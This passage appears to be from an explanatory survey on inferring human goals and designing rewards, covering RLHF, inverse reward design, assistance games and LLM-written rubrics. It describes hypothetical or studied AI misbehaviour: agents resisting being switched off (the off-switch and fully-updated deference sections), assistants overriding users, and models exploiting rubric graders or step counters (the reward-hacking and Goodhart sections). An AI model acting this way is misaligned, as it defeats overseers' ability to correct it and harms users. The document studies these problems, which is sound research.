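More observation does not resolve every ambiguity. Suppose the user sets an alarm for a run at half past five but goes back to sleep on four mornings out of five. If the user is noisily rational, they prefer sleep. But they may want to run and give too much weight to the comfort of the next ten minutes. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, however many mornings the assistant records. The first is a reason to cancel the alarm, and the second is a reason to help the user get up.

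Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because some planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that at least three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

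- The person wants nothing and acts out $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always maximises the immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always minimises the immediate reward.

Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The program for each absurd pair is only a few lines longer than that shortest program.

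By the same reasoning, if the planner $p$ and reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as $p$ would. For example, a user who pursues health fairly well acts exactly like one who pursues illness and gets nearly everything wrong. The second description is only slightly longer, but an assistant that accepted it would try to make the user ill.

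Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify the size of each bias. Evidence for this includes disagreements between cultures about what counts as rational. The rest of the argument doesn't need the conjecture, since simplicity couldn't pick out the sensible explanation even if it were only as complex as the absurd ones. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer has a very short name.

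People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that do not come from observation, and that an algorithm needs such assumptions too. Replies to their paper therefore differ mainly in what they assume.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not exclude the reversed explanation, which works equally well in every task. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the person's reward in some tasks. If some rewards are known, a neural network can learn from those tasks how the person plans, and researchers can then use it to infer the rewards in other tasks.

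They found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, agents will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

Known rewards are easier to find than they might seem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they wanted to avoid obstacles. A fitness assistant could similarly assume its user wants to avoid injury. A learner can also use many earlier tasks to learn which goals are common.

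A bias can even help an observer infer what someone wants, if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so only the optimist's choice reveals their goal. But the observer has to know about the optimism. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which analyses how large an error in the assumed behaviour model each method can tolerate, holds that nobody will realistically eliminate such errors except perhaps in very narrow domains.

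### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task. Many people who could not write a good training plan can tell which of two plans is better. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such choices to a reward $r$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is noisy rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. If plan A has a reward of 5 and plan B a reward of 3, the gap is 2 and the model predicts people will choose A in $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 88$ percent of comparisons. The predicted share is 50 percent for a gap of 0, 73 percent for a gap of 1 and 98 percent for a gap of 4.

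In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this formula to fit the reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, the answer $y^+$ that a person preferred and the answer $y^-$ that they rejected. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}.$$

If the model already scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient with respect to the score gap is about seven times as large.

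The scores have no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same number to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. So if a beginner's plan scores 7 and a marathon runner's plan scores 5, this does not show that the beginner's plan is better.

The model also assumes that a single reward explains all the choices. Suppose people prefer running to swimming because it is convenient, swimming to cycling because it is safer, and cycling to running because it is easier on the knees. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three activities the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for each pair.

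Disagreement between people causes a similar problem. Suppose half of a group of coaches rank an exercise plan first, a balanced plan second and a sleep plan last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair of plans splits the coaches evenly, so the reward model scores all three the same, as it would if the coaches had no preference and answered at random. Full rankings would separate the two cases, because the divided coaches would always put the balanced plan second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that comparisons of pairs cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

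Even when people agree, their judgements can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a person comparing two answers may reward confidence when the answer is wrong, and the problem is worse when the person sees only part of what the agent did. The data also record which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reward models therefore tend to learn surface features that correlate with winning. If the training plans that coaches prefer usually include a neat weekly table, the model may learn to reward tables.

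These weaknesses have not displaced the method. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls learning from comparisons central to aligning language models with human preferences and still treats RLHF as the standard approach. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the whole field as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Much recent work tries to loosen the single-reward assumption, for example by modelling several groups of people or by replacing the reward with a two-player game in which an answer does well if people prefer it to its rivals.

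### Treating a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also human behaviour. In *inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent infers which goals would have led a reasonable designer to write that reward for the situations they had in mind, rather than treating the reward as the definition of the goal. The method for combining several rewards in the previous section builds on the same idea.

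Let $w^*$ be the true weights on features of the world, such as the time spent on grass, and $\tilde{w}$ the weights that the designer wrote. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average amount of each feature that an agent encounters in the training environment when it follows the written reward. The probability that a designer with goal $w^*$ writes $\tilde{w}$ is then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto e^{\kappa\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde{\phi}},$$

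where a larger $\kappa$ means a better designer. In other words, designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training, by the standard of what they truly want. Bayes' rule reverses this to give the probability of each possible goal:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\kappa\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the agent's belief about $w^*$ before it sees the written reward. $Z(w^*)$ adds up the numerator over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each one, so the method approximates it.

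In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Its designer, Alice, tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and forgets that the world also contains lava. Since no training map has any lava, the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $Z$, so the agent learns from Alice's reward that grass is bad but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

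This uncertainty affects behaviour only if the agent plans cautiously. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 3 points, and crossing the lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0. An agent that maximises expected return takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent instead samples possible reward weights and chooses the path with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Under the worst weights, the shortcut scores 7 points less than going around, so the agent goes around.

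"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but training had given it no reason to avoid it. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. Robots that took the written reward literally often entered the lava in both versions, while those that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In the two-sensor version, the robot using inverse reward design headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

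In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no lava detector. The method still helped when Alice's reward was based directly on those measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

For the fitness assistant, the equivalent of lava might be an injured knee. If the designer tested a reward for steps only on healthy adults, the tests provide no evidence about what a thousand steps on a bad knee are worth, so a cautious assistant would suggest rest. But it would be equally wary of swimming if nobody in the tests had swum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect it will be essential to ask the designer follow-up questions.

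The method also requires the agent to know which situations the designer considered and which rewards they chose between, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states. The true goal has to be among the possibilities the agent considers. The experiments used simulated designers, whose errors may be less systematic than those of real designers.

### Agents that are uncertain about the goal

In the methods above, learning the goal and acting on it are mostly separate stages. *Assistance games*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, combine them. A person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the agent's action $a^R$ and the goal $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$. The agent starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as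 it watches the person act.

The best policy for such an agent may include asking a question, waiting, or starting with tasks that are useful under every plausible goal. The person can also act in ways that teach the agent what they want. For example, a user who wants shorter workouts might stop the first one after twenty minutes, expecting the assistant to infer the preference.

Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to let people overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth an amount $U$ to the person that the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows $U$ and chooses rationally approves the action only when $U$ is at least 0, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. This is at least $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],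 0)$, the value of the better of the other two options.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to the user, booking at once has an expected value of 10. If it asks first, the user agrees 60 percent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. Asking still helps when the assistant is more confident that the user wants the booking, but it adds only 0.5, compared with 8 in the first case.

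A small rate of human error is enough to remove it. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, whether through a slip, a bad connection or self-deception, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon) \times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

This falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent, and the assistant then books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car, should not be able to overrule a machine. Neth worries that the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which may be as hard to get right as the reward they replace.

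*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds further reasons for an agent not to defer to a person when each sees only part of the situation. Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can even make the agent defer less.

### When deference ends

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a further objection, about what happens after the agent has learned. It describes an agent that thinks the goal is one of three possibilities and starts to pursue the first. When people reach for the off switch, the agent takes this as evidence that the first goal is wrong. Letting them switch it off may then be better than guessing between the other two, because the people know which is right. But the agent could instead avoid being switched off, study the people until it knows the goal, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. An agent that foresees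 this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

Anyone who trusts the agent's initial beliefs can reply that this is not a failure. If those beliefs include the true goal and the agent updates them correctly, it resists being switched off only when that would leave people worse off by their own standards. The objection then concerns agents whose initial beliefs exclude the true goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

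*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could have this effect. In its example game, the agent has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward. In half of those cases, the error makes the agent choose an action worth −50 to the person, whatever the person orders. These cases reduce the expected value by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative. An off switch doesn't help if the agent can ignore it, because the faulty agent expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the expected value rises to 0.9, but a faulty agent may still avoid situations where the switch works.

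Milli and colleagues' 2017 paper on obedience suggests milder remedies. When people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model of their preferences can do better than one that always obeys. If its model leaves out something they care about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse. For example, a fitness assistant that considers steps and sleep but not pain might override a user who cancels a run because of a sore knee. Including irrelevant features in the model is safer because it makes the robot more obedient while it learns.

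The researchers also propose a way to check whether the robot's model is missing something. If the model is complete, a robot that fits its reward to a single order should almost always agree with that order. Their robot therefore obeys the first ten orders, tests how many it could have explained this way, and keeps obeying if it could not explain too many of them. In simulations where the model lacked features, this robot earned more reward than one without the check, and it did equally well when the model was complete.

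With these methods, the designer no longer has to write the goal itself, but must still supply a set of possible goals that includes it and an adequate model of how people express it. Uncertainty about the goal remains useful for as long as the agent has much to learn. This approach may be good enough for a fitness assistant, which the user can delete, but it offers only a weak guarantee for a system powerful enough to prevent people from correcting it.

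### AssistanceZero

Until recently, assistance games were also too hard to solve beyond toy problems with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. The world is an 11-by-10-by-10 grid with ten block types, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 when either does so incorrectly.

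The assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search method adapted from AlphaZero then plans with these predictions. The blueprint is available during training, so the network's predictions can be corrected against it.

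The researchers first tested the assistants for 1,000 episodes with a simulated person who had learned by imitating human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

They then trained AssistanceZero with a more realistic simulated person, who combined imitation with planning, and compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. The simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

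Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while uncertain about a complex goal. The researchers did not test learning from comparisons, which is hard to apply when most single actions are just steps left or right, so the results don't show whether assistance games beat it. They based the simulated people on only 18 recorded episodes with five players, but the assistant still worked with other people.

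Training also relied on conditions that don't exist in health: thousands of simulated building sessions, a collection of realistic houses to draw goals from, and an exact count of the correct blocks. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as goals, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. The reward would then depend on how well the judge interpreted the description.

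## Turning a request in words into a reward

Most users of a fitness assistant will type a request such as "make me healthier this year" rather than supply weights, rankings or demonstrations. Language models can turn such a request into a reward in two ways. A model can write a program that calculates the reward from measurements such as heart rate, or it can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a language model can then use to grade each of the agent's answers.

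### Reward programs

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for reward programs. They gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of a robot simulator, and repeated this loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new agent on each one.
3. A fixed score, such as how often the robot succeeds, identifies the best agent.
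4. Software summarises how that score and each part of the winning reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the summary and the winning code, and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, which produced 400 reward functions. The summary helps GPT-4 decide what to change. For example, if a penalty hardly varies during training, the agent is learning little from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the score, without these summaries, performance on nine of the tasks fell by an average of 28.6 percent.

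Eureka's rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, and the average improvement was 52 percent. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for those rewards. But Eureka chose its rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same score that was later used to compare them with the human-written ones.

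Eureka also did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. A fitness coach might know that sleep and knee pain matter without being able to write a formula that combines them.

Each round of Eureka revises only the best reward so far, so a search can get stuck improving a mediocre idea. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every reward in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which alternates between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. The language model can adjust one reward, combine it with other high-scoring rewards, or write a deliberately different one.

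Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven robot tasks, allowing each method 80 reward functions per task. On their scale, 0 is the result of training directly on the task score and 1 is the result of the human-written reward. With GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. Much of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm. The human-written reward barely worked there, scoring 0.11 against 0.04 for the task score alone, so RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as almost 11 on the scale. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. The gap is wider with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, at about 1.25 and 0.83, so the tree search seems to help more with a less capable language model.

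*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with requests that contain several requirements. A language model writes one reward component per requirement, tests and corrects each separately, and then searches for the weights. When the researchers made the weight on energy use 500 times too large, the search needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet all the requirements again. A designer could make a similar mistake in the fitness assistant by counting single steps where the formula expects thousands. However, the method first turns each requirement into a numerical target, such as zero violations of a limit. It can find weights that deliver seven hours' sleep and 8,000 steps, but someone still has to decide whether those are the right targets.

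### The score behind the search

Eureka and RF-Agent both look for the reward function $R$ that solves

$$\max_R \; F\bigl(A(R)\bigr).$$

Here $A(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$, and $F$ is the fixed score for the finished behaviour. The language model writes $R$, but people wrote $F$ before the search began. $R$ is useful because $F$ is often too sparse to train on directly. But the search only finds better ways to raise $F$, so it can't correct an $F$ that measures the wrong thing.

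The robot tasks came with such scores. For the fitness assistant, $F$ would have to measure how much healthier the user became, but working out how to measure that is most of what the designer wanted the language model to do. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper on a car-racing game, notes that success can be too vague or too complex to define numerically, and that a score based on expert judgement can be too expensive to use during training.

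The designer can't avoid the problem by choosing the program under which agents earn the most reward. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that the language model might then just increase the coefficients. Its search uses separate measures, such as how often the agents reach their destination without colliding. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) likewise tells its language model that earning more of the designed reward is not in itself progress on the task.

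Another option is to have a language model write $F$ as well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) does this from the user's description of the system and the objective. *SEES* (2026) has a language model write a success test for each instruction to a household robot. On 900 recorded attempts at 18 tasks, all four reported figures for agreement between these tests and the official ones were between 95.9 and 98.2 percent.

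Even when a test agrees closely with the official one, a robot that passes may not have followed the instruction, because both tests can leave out the same thing. If the instruction is to bring a glass of water to the table, and both tests check only whether the glass is on the table, a robot that spills the water on the way passes. The fitness assistant's test might require 8,000 steps a day and a lower resting heart rate by December. A user who ran all autumn on an injured knee could pass it.

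*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot forward. The robot could earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. A trot is easier to recognise than to define, so ROOT uses a language model that can process video to compare recordings of each trained robot with the request and describe what is wrong. Other language models use these descriptions and a record of all earlier attempts to choose which reward to revise and how.

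On seven simulated tasks, three other video models gave ROOT's robots an average of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, against 3.56 for the best earlier method. People preferred ROOT's robots in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the task. In three of the tasks, the researchers also measured how accurately the robots coordinated their legs. Average accuracy fell from 51 to 11 percent without the record of earlier attempts, and to 2 percent without the video feedback as well.

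People judging from video can miss large differences in measured performance. For trotting, the panel gave ROOT 4.67 and an earlier method 4.61, although their measured accuracies were 86.8 and 9.8 percent. This measure also includes speed and smoothness, so the low figure does not prove that the legs moved in the wrong order. The measurements can also leave out something that people see. For a crab-like sideways walk, people preferred ROOT's robots to those of the other methods taken together, although one of those methods scored 65 percent on leg coordination and ROOT only 48 percent. For health, people have no video of the finished behaviour to judge.

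### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric needs no numerical score for the finished behaviour. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write criteria for about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe initial dose is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula correctly, 5 for recommending about 150 units, 4 for explaining why the first dose should be smaller, and some points for lesser items. A simple check of the final answer would test only whether the response recommended about 150 units.

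If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding pitfalls 0.9. They also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall but makes it harder to see how much each criterion counted.

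They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher than training on marks from a grader without a rubric. In a further test on 1,000 of the conversations, the contribution of expert knowledge is easier to see:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader with no further help | 23.9% |
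| Grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a good reference answer improved the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, but nobody has a reference answer for a request like "make me healthier". The main HealthBench comparison also used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers both in training and in the final test, so some of the 31 percent gain may reflect that model's grading biases. This doesn't apply to the 7 percent gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

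*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 130,000 everyday requests. The researchers generated several answers of varying quality to each request and had a language model list the ways an answer could fail. Each possible failure became a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. A language model graded every answer 25 times on each question, and a program also checked simple requirements, such as whether a certain word appeared. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

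Their model improved on all five benchmarks they used, while training with reward models fitted to human comparisons gave mixed results. The title still overstates the result, because training with one of those reward models gave a much better score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8 percent, against 36.2 for their model). In early experiments, their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers fixed this by adding the same requirement to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

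### A rubric for a sore knee

Suppose the fitness assistant's user writes, "My knee hurts after running. What should I do this week to get healthier?" Answer A tells them not to run, to swim on Monday and Thursday, and to see a doctor if the knee still hurts on Sunday. Answer B gives a seven-day timetable with three runs, a bedtime and a step target, and also recommends a doctor if the pain lasts. A is better for the knee. The rubric below uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights:

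| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids running while the knee hurts (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains when to see a doctor (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a plan for every day (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Sets a bedtime (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Sets a step target (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.7/3.0 = 0.57** | **2.0/3.0 = 0.67** |

B scores higher, although every label in the rubric is reasonable. The three criteria that only B meets have a combined weight of 1.3, more than the 1.0 for avoiding running. If the designer raises the weight for avoiding running to 3, A scores $3.7/5.0 = 0.74$ and B scores $2.0/5.0 = 0.40$. But each further optional criterion that only B meets adds 0.3 to the weight needed to keep A ahead, so B can score higher again if the rubric gets longer.

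A firmer solution is to give no reward to any answer that breaks an essential rule. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates *hard rules*, which make an answer unacceptable if broken, from *principles*, which an answer can satisfy to varying degrees. But its hard rules must be explicit requirements, so avoiding running would not count as one here, because the user never asked for it.

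All of this assumes that the grader applies the criteria correctly. Suppose B adds the sentence "always listen to your knee" and keeps the three runs. A careless grader might count this as avoiding running while the knee hurts, and B would then score a perfect 1 under either set of weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for cases where the grader accepts an empty assurance or general safety advice in place of the required content.

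### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training exploits such mistakes. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a much more accurate one. Every 25 training steps, they used a panel of three leading language models to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

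With the weak grader on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the new credits, by weight, early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the accurate grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer never made, or accepted an answer just because it was on the right topic.

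More accurate grading did not solve the whole problem. The panel compared the model's answers to medical questions from before and after training with the accurate grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

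Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics contained too many requirements and too few prohibitions. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or go off topic. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the judges without a rubric were also language models. Still, the fitness rubric above has the same imbalance, with two thirds of its weight on things to include, and B wins because of it.

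The problem may lie less in the rubrics than in training on them for a long time. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) used generated rubrics only to choose the best of five answers from a model that had never seen the rubrics. Five of the 18 hard tasks had no honest answer to choose. For the other 13, the chosen answer was never dishonest. This is a small test, but it suggests that a rubric can be adequate for choosing among ordinary answers and still fail when a model has thousands of training steps to adapt to it.

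Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues built graders with known biases to study which ones a model discovers and how far it exploits them.

### Choosing between a program and a rubric

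A user can read a rubric but probably not a reward program. Someone with a sore knee could look at the table above and object to the weight on running, but in Python the same mistake might be hidden in an exponential function of several variables. *iRULER* (2026), a tool for evaluating writing with a language model, lets users write their own criteria, set the weights and get feedback on the quality of the rubric. But the objective also depends on how the grader interprets the rubric, which users can't tell from reading it. A program, by contrast, always gives the same reward for the same measurements, and a programmer can check why.

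Reward programs take more training to find. Eureka trained up to 400 agents per task, and RF-Agent up to 512 on its hardest tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated training makes such methods slow and computationally demanding. If each candidate reward for the fitness assistant needed a 36-week trial, testing even 80 of them would be infeasible without a realistic simulated user. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) avoids repeated training by learning from earlier tasks which quantities affect success, then writing a new reward in one attempt. Without that guidance, the language model often added terms that sounded sensible but had no effect on the result, and on some hard tasks the robots almost never succeeded.

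With rubrics, grading takes most of the computing time. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight high-end processors to grade their answers, compared with three hours to train the model. Using 5 grades per question instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half, but the gains became less consistent. Grading does not put any user at risk, since the grader needs only the text of the advice. But this means the reward judges advice as a human rater might, before its effects are known, which Silver and Sutton criticise. The assistant learns to write plans that look healthy, whether or not they are, unless the rubric is applied to what happened to the user afterwards.

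A vague request causes different problems depending on how it is turned into a reward. Given "make me healthier this year", a language model writing a reward program is likely to use heart rate, sleep and steps, because the program can read those. The program will run without errors but leave out what it can't read, such as a bad knee. When a robot's reward is wrong, the robot often falls over or stands still, and the designer notices. A poor reward for health may be harder to notice, because it can produce a year of plausible advice.

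Methods that use a language model to write rubrics differ in how much the model may infer from the request. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software, allows zero to two additional criteria per request, each based on explicit words in it. The fitness request's only concrete detail is "this year", so this method would add almost nothing to its general rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* also includes expectations that a competent reader would infer. These could include avoiding injuries, but they could equally include losing weight, which this user may not want. If the assistant shows the user the rubric before training on it, the user can remove a wrong guess.

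## Detecting an exploited reward during training and correcting it

A reward can pass every check before training and still fail once an agent has had time to exploit it. Suppose the designer trains the fitness assistant with a reward based on steps, sleep and heart rate. At first, its users walk more and get fitter as the reward rises. Later, the assistant starts recommending bumpy bus rides, which the wristband counts as steps, and the reward keeps rising while the users' health declines.

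This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Over-optimisation* means training past the point where the goal starts to suffer. Since almost every proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, the designer has to watch for over-optimisation during training.

### How the goal rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of this pattern. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then trained language models on a proxy's scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

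They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the trained policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average over the trained policy's answers $y$ of $\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in a hundred attempts, the divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, $d$, which is about 2.1 in this case. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score changes by

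$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score stops rising when $\ln d = a/b - 1 = 1.5$, at a distance of about 4.5 and a gain of 1.8. It is back to its starting value when $\ln d = a/b = 2.5$, at a distance of about 12. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, the whole gain disappears about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

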